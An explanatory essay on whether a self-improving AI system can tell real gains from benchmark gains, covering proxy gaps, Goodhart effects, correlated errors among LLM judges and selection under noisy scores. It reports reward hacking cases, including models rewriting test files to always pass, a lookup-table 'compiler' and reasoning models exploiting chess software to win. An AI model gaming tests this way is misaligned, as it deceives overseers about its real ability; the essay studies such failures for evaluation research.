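# Can an AI system tell that it is improving when it can only check itself against an incomplete test?

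## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark score stands in for an ability that is harder to observe, such as doing a job well. This substitution matters most when an AI system works on improving itself or designing its successor, because the system uses scores to decide which changes to keep. If a change raises the score but not the ability, the system will keep it and will not be able to detect the mistake from its own records.

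Tom Reed, whom Lawfare lists as co-host of the 80,000 Hours podcast and a former staff member of the UK's AI Security Institute, posed the problem in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026). Reed imagines that Claude 8, a future version of Anthropic's AI model, has devised a new algorithm for building Claude 9, and asks whether the algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 has only the results of a "Become-POTUS eval", a test of the skill that doesn't include an election. Reed warns that the essay is often flippant, but the difficulty is an ordinary one. Elections are rare and nobody can rerun them, and a test that leaves them out may reward something else.

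Reed thinks the system would struggle to tell. In Reed's view, an AI system that improved itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence (ability far beyond that of the best humans in most fields). It would really be getting better at the tests, and the gains would not carry over to the outside world. Reed calls this particular worry "entirely unoriginal" and treats coding as an exception to much of it.

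Coding is a convenient example for defining some terms because both the test and the real outcome can be observed. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, receives a bug report from an open-source project and writes a patch. Unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour, grade the patch automatically. The agent's developer also wants the patch to be acceptable to the project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it. But in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

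The *target skill* is the ability to write patches that maintainers accept. Social scientists would call it a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. One can only observe the skill on particular occasions. *Ground truth* is a direct record of whether it succeeded, in this case the maintainer's decision on the patch. Ground truth can be noisy, since two maintainers may disagree about the same code, but it concerns what the developer cares about.

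The share of patches that pass the unit tests is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target skill. Developers use it because running tests is faster and cheaper than having a maintainer read the code. The *proxy gap* is the difference between the proxy's value and the level of the target skill. If 80% of an agent's patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

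Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a quantity of this kind into a benchmark of 30 programming jobs, which range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can run one suite of tests as often as its budget allows, and these check each feature separately. A second suite, which the agent never sees, combines the same features in the way a user would. For a database, the visible tests check that the program can join two tables and, separately, that it can group rows; a hidden test runs a query that does both. The gap is then

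Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that meets the specification passes both suites, so Δ should be zero. But the hidden suite is also a proxy, so Δ will miss any fault that neither suite covers, such as code that works but is hard to maintain.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a developer or a training process selects for a high score on the proxy. Picking the better of two patches by their test results applies a little pressure. Generating a thousand patches and keeping the top scorer applies far more, and so does training the model on its test results for many rounds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how people can use a metric so heavily that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful.

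*Reward hacking* means raising the score that training or search optimizes without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a clear example. A model works on an arithmetic puzzle and earns a proxy reward of 1 if a test file reports success, while a separate exact check determines the true reward. The model hacks the reward when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. It can do this by editing the files, either changing the puzzle's numbers until a trivial answer fits or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

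In ordinary software that pair of values is weaker evidence, since the tests can also miss an unintentional bug. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless count every positive gap as reward hacking. Their cases range from features that work alone but fail to share data with each other to a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs. Most people would call only the lookup table cheating. A proxy gap can be wide without any hacking, for instance when an agent has never learned a project's conventions and the tests do not cover them.

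### Goodhart's law

The general observation behind these terms comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets seemed to fare worst. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper given at a conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. In a later encyclopedia entry on the law, Goodhart called this a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited empirical observation behind it. The wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on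 the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is more cautious, and neither version specifies how much pressure a measure can bear before it fails.

### Level, direction and rate

A developer may use a test score to estimate the level of a skill, such as the percentage of patches that maintainers would accept, or only the direction of change, meaning whether the new version is better than the old one. A forecaster usually wants the rate of change, in points gained per year or per round of improvement. A test can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

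To see why, write the score x of a version as the sum of its true skill s, the test's bias b for that version, and an error e that comes from the luck of which tasks the test happens to contain. The bias is the part of the proxy gap that would remain on an endlessly long test of the same kind. The difference between an old version (1) and a new version (2) is then

x₂ − x₁ = (s₂ − s₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

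Leave luck aside for the moment. To learn the level of the skill, the developer has to know the bias. To learn the direction of change, the developer needs only that the bias be the same for both versions, because it then cancels. Some invented figures for the coding agent:

| Version | Maintainers accept | Tests pass | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| New, with the same bias | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
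| New, after heavy optimisation against the tests | 35% | 75% | 40 points |

The first two scores are both wrong by 20 points, but the difference between them is correct. A developer who could see only the test results would ship the last version, which has the highest score but the least skill.

A biased test can rank versions correctly and still misstate how fast they are improving. If the tests pass three patches for every two that maintainers would accept, the ranking is still right, but each gain looks 50% larger than it is. A bias that slowly grows is worse. If it adds two points each round, an agent that has not improved will appear to have gained 20 points after ten rounds. In its study, METR separates the level of maintainers' acceptance from its rate of growth, and is much more confident that acceptance is lower than the test score than that it is rising more slowly.

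*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, gives an example of biases that nearly cancel when models are compared. It recomputed its scores after dropping one source of cases at a time. Individual scores moved by up to 13.5 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed broadly similar. The same model came top and the same one came bottom each time, although at least one model in between moved five places. Every version of the test therefore identified the same best model, but each gave a different estimate of how often a model was right.

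*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines when this cancelling fails. It analyses 22 benchmarks for AI agents, with particular attention to the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not affect their ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can, and in the paper's data this second effect was often large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a ranking was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, depending on the benchmark, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Such rankings are therefore reliable enough for a buyer choosing between two finished products, but often not for a researcher who wants to credit the gain to a better model.

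Unequal preparation has the same effect as an ill-matched scaffold. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two related sets of mathematics problems. The rankings agreed much better after every model had the same short practice on each benchmark before being tested on it. This is consistent with the models having started with different familiarity with the tasks, though agreement between two tests does not prove that either measures the target skill correctly. A developer can also deliberately add a benchmark's own datasets to its model's training, which changes the bias for that model alone even though the test procedure is the same for everyone. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as manipulation of the ranking, much like the manipulation of an election.

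A system creates this inequality when it selects its successor by test score. Selecting for a high x favours both a high s and a high b, because the score does not separate them. The old version and the candidate have also had different exposure to the test, because the candidate was chosen for scoring well on it. So once the test guides the search, it is doubtful that the two versions have equal bias, which is the assumption that made a biased test usable.

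SpecBench shows how large the gap between visible and hidden test scores can be in code. Nearly every agent that Zhao and colleagues ran came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. With Anthropic's agent Claude Code, three different search methods reached almost the same visible score and left gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Longer search did not remove the gap, which stayed above zero throughout the typical run and often grew as the search went on in the worst runs.

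In the same experiments, stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Bias can therefore shrink as skill rises, and a test can then hide an improvement. If two models both score near the maximum on the visible tests, replacing the weaker one with the stronger will barely change the visible score, even though far more of the hidden tests now pass. Neither a flat visible score nor a rising one is enough to establish whether a system has improved.

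### Too few items and the wrong items

A test with too few items can mislead by chance. This *sampling error*, the e in the equation, has a predictable size. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that passes half of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. With 10,000 tasks, the margin falls to about 1 point. Comparisons between two versions of an agent are often somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both take the same tasks, so part of the sampling error is common to both and cancels.

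Even a fairly large test cannot reliably detect small gains. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark with 899 items, reports that it cannot distinguish models less than roughly 2 points apart at the 95% level. Its broad ranking is more stable, with the leading model keeping first place in 94% of random draws of half the items. The limit on small differences matters more for a system that improves itself in many small steps, since any one step may be worth less than 2 points.

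The other fault is that the items measure something other than the target skill. Psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Content validity, one part of this, is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of that phenomenon. Unit tests have poor content validity if the target skill is writing code that maintainers accept, because maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's standards. Adding more tests of the program's behaviour will not measure that. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can give consistent scores while leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover.

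Hardy and colleagues give the limit a formula. For a single benchmark, in simplified notation, the reliability R of a ranking of models is

R = M / (M + T/t + S/k + E/(t·k))

Here M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and E the remaining noise; t is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t·k) towards zero but doesn't change S/k, so R can't exceed M/(M + S/k) however many tasks the test has. With the scaffolds the benchmarks used, infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

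Using a wider variety of benchmarks helps more. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking across diverse agent tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. They caution that a ranking that holds up on new tasks like those in the benchmarks may still fail to represent real uses, because all nine benchmarks can omit the same thing.

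A developer can separate the two faults with two checks. The first is to run the agent on fresh tasks of the same kind, again scored by unit tests. A clear drop suggests that the old score was partly due to the particular items, either by luck or because the developer had kept whichever version did best on them. The second is to ask maintainers to review the patches that pass. If the score holds on fresh tasks but maintainers still refuse half the patches, the items are of the wrong kind, and adding more of them would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. The first check needs only more tests, but the second needs ground truth, which Claude 8 lacks in Reed's question.

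## What can be inferred about accuracy without known answers

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and nobody knows the right answers. The system can measure how often it answered yes, how confident it was, and how often it gave the same answer when asked twice. These measurements do not determine its accuracy. If every correct answer were reversed, they would stay the same, but a perfect score would become zero. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) describes a program that learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. If someone then swaps the meanings of the two labels, the program is wrong about every image it used to get right, and no number of unlabelled images can reveal the change.

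Estimating accuracy without known answers therefore requires an assumption about how the outputs relate to the truth. The assumption may be reasonable, but the outputs cannot confirm it.

### The impossibility result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied what a developer can infer about a system's accuracy after a *distribution shift*, a change in the inputs the system receives. They assumed the developer knows exactly how inputs and correct answers were related in the old setting and exactly which inputs occur in the new one. They proved that even this developer can work out an arbitrary system's accuracy in the new setting only if this knowledge also determines how correct answers depend on inputs there. A developer who knew that dependence could write down the best possible answers. In general, then,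 estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor, and no single method of estimation works for every kind of shift.

An invented example shows how the method fails. A clinic diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. Of last month's 1,000 patients, 500 had flu, and 450 of those had a fever. Of the 500 without flu, 200 had a fever. The rule was right 750 times, an accuracy of 75%. This month 800 of 1,000 patients have a fever, and no one has been tested for flu. If there is an outbreak and flu causes fever as often as before, then 800 patients have flu and the rule's accuracy has risen to 84%. If instead the clinic has started turning away some people without a fever, and patients with a fever are as likely to have flu as before, then accuracy has fallen to about 73%. The unlabelled records are the same in both cases, so the clinic cannot tell from them whether its rule now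 works better or worse.

Accuracy estimates can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues use labelled data from the old setting to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the known accuracy. The share of answers above the same threshold in the new setting then estimates accuracy there. On a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, though they note that it too must fail on some changes of setting. They kept the classifier fixed and changed only its inputs. A system that improves itself also changes the classifier, and the new version's confidence may not relate to accuracy in the same way as the old version's.

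### Three judges with independent errors

A common way to get more information is to ask several judges. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The algorithm guesses the true responses from the current error rates, updates the error rates from those guesses, and repeats.

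For three judges who each mark answers right or wrong, there is an exact solution, which Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived from how often the judges agree. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two judges whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

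2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a judge's edge over guessing: 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include the first judge, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, leaves

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the agreement rates are a₁₂ = 0.74, a₁₃ = 0.66 and a₂₃ = 0.62. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Taking the positive square root gives the first judge an edge of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The other two accuracies are then 0.8 and 0.7, all calculated without knowing any correct answers. But 0.64 also has a negative square root, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 that fit the agreement rates equally well. This is the exchanged-labels problem again, and ruling it out requires assuming that the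 judges are better than chance.

The independence assumption can be reasonable when judges use different evidence. Platanios and colleagues tested their methods on a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as fruit or vehicle. One of its classifiers used the spelling of the phrase and another used the words around it. Even with a relaxed form of the assumption, the estimates in that domain and one other came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. To secure independence, Steinhardt and Liang built each test image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then dimmed the images to create a shift. Their error estimates were accurate, but they call the requirement of three independent views the most restrictive part of their framework.

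Now suppose the three judges share a misconception that leads them all to give the same wrong mark on a fifth of the items, and they behave as before on the rest. The agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696, because the judges always agree on that fifth.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the shared error | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
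| Third | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

All three judges have become less accurate, but all three estimates have gone up, because agreement can come from a shared misconception or from an easy item, and the marks don't show which. The same marks could have come from judges who were all *right* on that fifth of the items. Their accuracies would then be 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76, close to the estimates.

Adding more judges does not remove the difficulty, because there are always N fewer equations than unknowns. N judges give 2ᴺ − N − 1 observable agreement rates, but there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, including the rate at which each group of judges errs together. Platanios and colleagues choose, from the infinitely many solutions, the one in which errors are as independent as possible. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (2017) adds logical rules to the agreement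 rates. For example, if nothing can be both a fruit and a vehicle, a system that assigns both labels to one phrase must have made a mistake. Such rules expose inconsistent errors, but they can't detect a misconception that the system applies consistently.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers a panel of language models that label items as positive or negative, and allows the models' errors to depend on each other in any way. The models' reports are then compatible with any true share of positives from 0% to 100%, because the models might produce the same pattern of reports on positive items as on negative ones, in which case the reports carry no information. Assuming only that positive items get at least as many positive reports as negative items do doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

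### Language models share their errors

How much this matters for AI depends on how similar different models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

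The effect can be stronger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

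Correlation can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

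Some of Kohli's figures may overstate the problem. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Hard items also make judges err together even when they share no bias, although Kohli's adjustment for difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on the main dataset.

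Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in more recent models judging which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models, barely changed the correlation on this dataset. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but if the pattern is general, agreement between models becomes less informative about the remaining errors as the models improve.

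A panel can still judge accurately. The three frontier models' majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, and according to the study, the effective number of votes does not predict a panel's accuracy. But agreement between models does not measure accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Without the human labels, a developer could have measured only the models' agreement with each other.

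### How many labels a judge can replace

A few known answers can do what any number of unlabelled votes cannot. Suppose a *judge model*, a language model that grades answers, accepts 70% of a system's answers. Suppose also that the developer has tested the judge on an *audit set*, a collection of tasks with known answers that serve only for checking. The judge accepted at least 90% of right answers and rejected at least 80% of wrong ones. By a formula of Chen and colleagues, the system's accuracy θ must then satisfy

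(0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.80 ≤ θ ≤ 0.70 / 0.90

or between 62.5% and about 78%. This needs no assumption about independence, but the judge's error rates have to apply to the version under test. If a new version makes mistakes that the judge finds harder to spot, rates measured on the old version will give the wrong bounds.

A developer could avoid this by labelling some of the new version's answers and using the judge for the rest. The developer takes the judge's average mark on a large number of answers and corrects it by the average difference between the judge's marks and the true marks on the labelled ones. The result is unbiased however poor the judge is, but its precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the true marks. With unlimited judging, the developer needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as without a judge for the same precision.

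*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without the judge therefore still needs at least 500 with it, no matter how many answers it grades. In the paper's experiments, the judge usually saved fewer labels than this limit allows. It reduced the number needed by more than half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones, which is the opposite of a system grading its successor.

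Without labels, a weak judge can rank better models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a judge that would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly grades other models against its own answers. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more. It agrees with the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B is right on the 80 and 15 more, so it is more accurate than Model A, but it scores only 85. A model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when the graded models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, and in a test with a Llama model as judge, the ranking of ten leading models was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in their leaderboard data, where judges overrated models weaker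 than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

### When checking is easier than producing

The limit on label savings does not apply to a judge that is right more often than the model it grades. A system could meet this condition when grading its own work if it were better at checking answers than at producing them, as a person may recognise a correct crossword solution without being able to find it.

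Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the relevant quantity the *generation-verification gap*. A model produces several answers, grades them and keeps those with high grades, and the gap is the resulting rise in quality. Training on the kept answers can then make the model produce better answers at the first attempt. If a model is right with probability b, and accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the accuracy of the answers it keeps is

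bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If 60% of a model's answers are right (b = 0.6), and it accepts 90% of its right answers (t = 0.9) and 45% of its wrong ones (f = 0.45), then keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. Filtering leaves accuracy unchanged if the model accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and lowers it if the model accepts wrong answers more often.

All three cases occur. Song and colleagues measured the gap on school mathematics problems for Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes, as a percentage relative to the room for improvement. When the models graded answers in a multiple-choice format, the gap was about +7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step before giving a yes-or-no verdict, its gap was +1.8%. So the same model could improve its answers with one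 checking method and make them worse with another. Measuring t and f requires known answers, so a model's own grades cannot establish which case applies.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that checking can fail because a judge uses the candidate answer before committing to its own. Zhou tested a judge on wrong answers to mathematics problems, including ones that training had tuned to win a judge's approval. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution but also showed it the candidate answer, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate. A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve the problems itself.

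This protection is limited by how well the judge can solve the problems itself. In Zhou's main experiment, the model answered in a format that suppressed its reasoning and was right about 20% of the time. When the judge solved the same problems itself, it was right on roughly 93% of those the model had got wrong. Adding judges from other model families was less effective. Before any training against a judge, judges from three families all accepted the same 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% their individual acceptance rates would predict if their judgments were independent.

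Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the premise that training a model on its own evaluations cannot create information the model lacks. But it can make the model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly, which they call *sharpening*. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the model assigns to an answer.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts and gives three different wrong answers in 20% each. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question from 40% to 100%. On another question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, so the same training lowers its accuracy from 30% to zero. The model becomes equally confident in both cases. Sharpening therefore helps overall if the most common answer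 is right often enough, and it can benefit a user who asks only once. But the model must already produce that answer often enough for sampling to find it. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the amount of sampling needed depends on how much probability the starting model gives to its best answers, so an answer that it produces once in a million attempts will rarely turn up in a thousand.

"Experiments in which models train on their own judgments" covers whether models gain or lose in practice. "How selecting on an incomplete test separates score from skill" covers a further problem, which arises when a score has guided many rounds of selection.

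### Ground truth inside a computer

In some domains a system can obtain ground truth without asking anyone. A chess program can play against itself, and the rules determine with certainty who won. The result doesn't depend on any judgment about good play, so it can't share the program's errors. But a win over an earlier version doesn't prove that the program is strong against opponents with a different style.

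Running a program is similarly reliable for a narrower question. If the task is to sort a given list faster, a computer can check the order of the output and time the run. Running the program checks the target skill completely only when that skill concerns what the program does on inputs the system can try. Running it does not show whether maintainers would accept the code, and a set of tests may omit the input on which the program fails.

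Formal proof comes closest to a complete internal check. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. One check covers every case the theorem applies to, even if there are infinitely many. Finding the proof may take decades while checking it is routine, so the generation-verification gap is very large. The checker also doesn't become more likely to accept an invalid proof as the prover improves.

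An AI system that writes its proofs in Lean would not need a stronger mathematician to confirm the reasoning. People would still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written.

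## How selecting on an incomplete test separates score from skill

Most skills have no checker as complete as Lean, so a system that improves itself has to use a test that is incomplete or contains errors to choose between versions of itself. The test score may match skill well across ordinary versions, but the match is usually worse among the top-scoring ones. Whether the system still improves depends on why score and skill disagree.

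### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur together.

The regressional effect arises because selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. In *best-of-n sampling*, for example, a language model writes n answers to a question and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks one. The chance that the reward model has overrated the chosen answer grows with n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Any inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional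 effect as the easiest of the four to correct, using Bayesian statistics.

In the extremal effect, optimisation moves a system into a region where the usual relationship between score and skill no longer holds. A reward model learns from ordinary answers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that if training pushes a language model too hard towards high reward, it eventually produces nonsense that scores well. This failure of extrapolation is harder to anticipate because the behaviour can change sharply.

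The causal effect occurs when a system changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score but adds no information.

In the adversarial effect, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, were told to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

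A longer test reduces the regressional effect where the error is luck, but it does little against the other three.

### Normal errors: a real gain, overstated

We can calculate how much harm selection does in simple cases. Write score = skill + error, where error now includes luck and the test's bias for a particular version. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate successors, whose skill and error are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

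The highest of the 1,000 scores is about 4.6 on average. Skill and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the top scorer's expected skill is about 2.3. Selecting on the score does improve skill, but the score overstates the gain by a factor of two. Selecting on skill directly would have given an expected skill of about 3.2.

In general, if skill has variance V and error has variance W, a candidate with score x has expected skill

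x · V / (V + W)

Searching more candidates still helps. The highest-scoring of a million candidates has an expected score of 6.9 and an expected skill of 3.4. But the correlation between score and skill falls from 0.71 across all candidates to only about 0.24 among those that score above 4.6, so the score is a poor guide to which of the top scorers are more skilled.

### Heavy-tailed errors: almost no gain

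Errors are *heavy-tailed* if very large ones, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. A test that scores programs by how much faster they run might have such errors, since a timing bug could make a program appear a thousand times faster.

If skill is distributed as before but the chance that the error exceeds z is 1/z² for any z above 1, then one candidate in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 above 100. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates now scores about 56 on average, but its expected skill is about 0.08. Even a skill of 5 is extremely rare, so a score of 56 must come almost entirely from error, and a candidate of any skill can have an error that large.

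The winner's expected skill falls as the system searches more candidates, from about 0.3 with 100 candidates to 0.003 with a million. Among the top scorers, a higher score is a sign of lower skill. A candidate that scores 10 has an expected skill of about 0.3, while one that scores 50 has about 0.06. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds this negative correlation when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

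*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if error is independent of skill and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected skill of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. Selecting only the most extreme scorers then yields no more skill, on average, than choosing at random.

They also show that a common safeguard can fail. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty, based on KL divergence, for departing from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is zero when the behaviour is unchanged. Suppose the trained model behaves as before, except that with probability c/t it gives an answer with an enormous reward t. Its average reward rises by about c. If rewards are heavy-tailed, the original model already gives such answers often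 enough that the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. The model can therefore raise its average reward by any amount with almost no penalty and without becoming more useful.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their errors were heavy-tailed. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal, and a search for unusually high-scoring texts found only small gains. These results suggest light-tailed errors, though the search could not cover all possible texts.

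### An omitted quality: a loss

If the test's errors are independent of skill, the top-scoring candidate is at worst about as skilled as a random one. The winner can be less skilled than a random candidate when improving a quality the test measures takes effort away from one it omits.

Suppose an agent divides two units of effort between making code pass its tests (x) and making it easy to maintain (y). The value of the code is √x + √y, so effort on either one has diminishing returns, and the tests measure only x.

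| Effort on tests (x) | Effort on maintainability (y) | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

At first, the score and the value rise together. Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 then doubles the score but lowers the value from 2 to 1.41. Greater ability may not make up for this loss. If the agent becomes twice as productive and spends all four of its units of effort on the tests, the score is 4 but the value is 2, so the code is no better than when the agent divided two units equally.

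This is a small version of a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits a quality eventually makes the user worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. First, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns or steepening trade-offs can ensure. Second, the omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. In the table it cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

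One example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens if they reward any other pair.

The result depends on the trade-off between qualities. If the code's value were 2x + y, moving effort from an equal split to the tests alone would raise that value from 3 to 4, so leaving maintainability out of the test would do no harm.

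### When a proxy is safe to optimise

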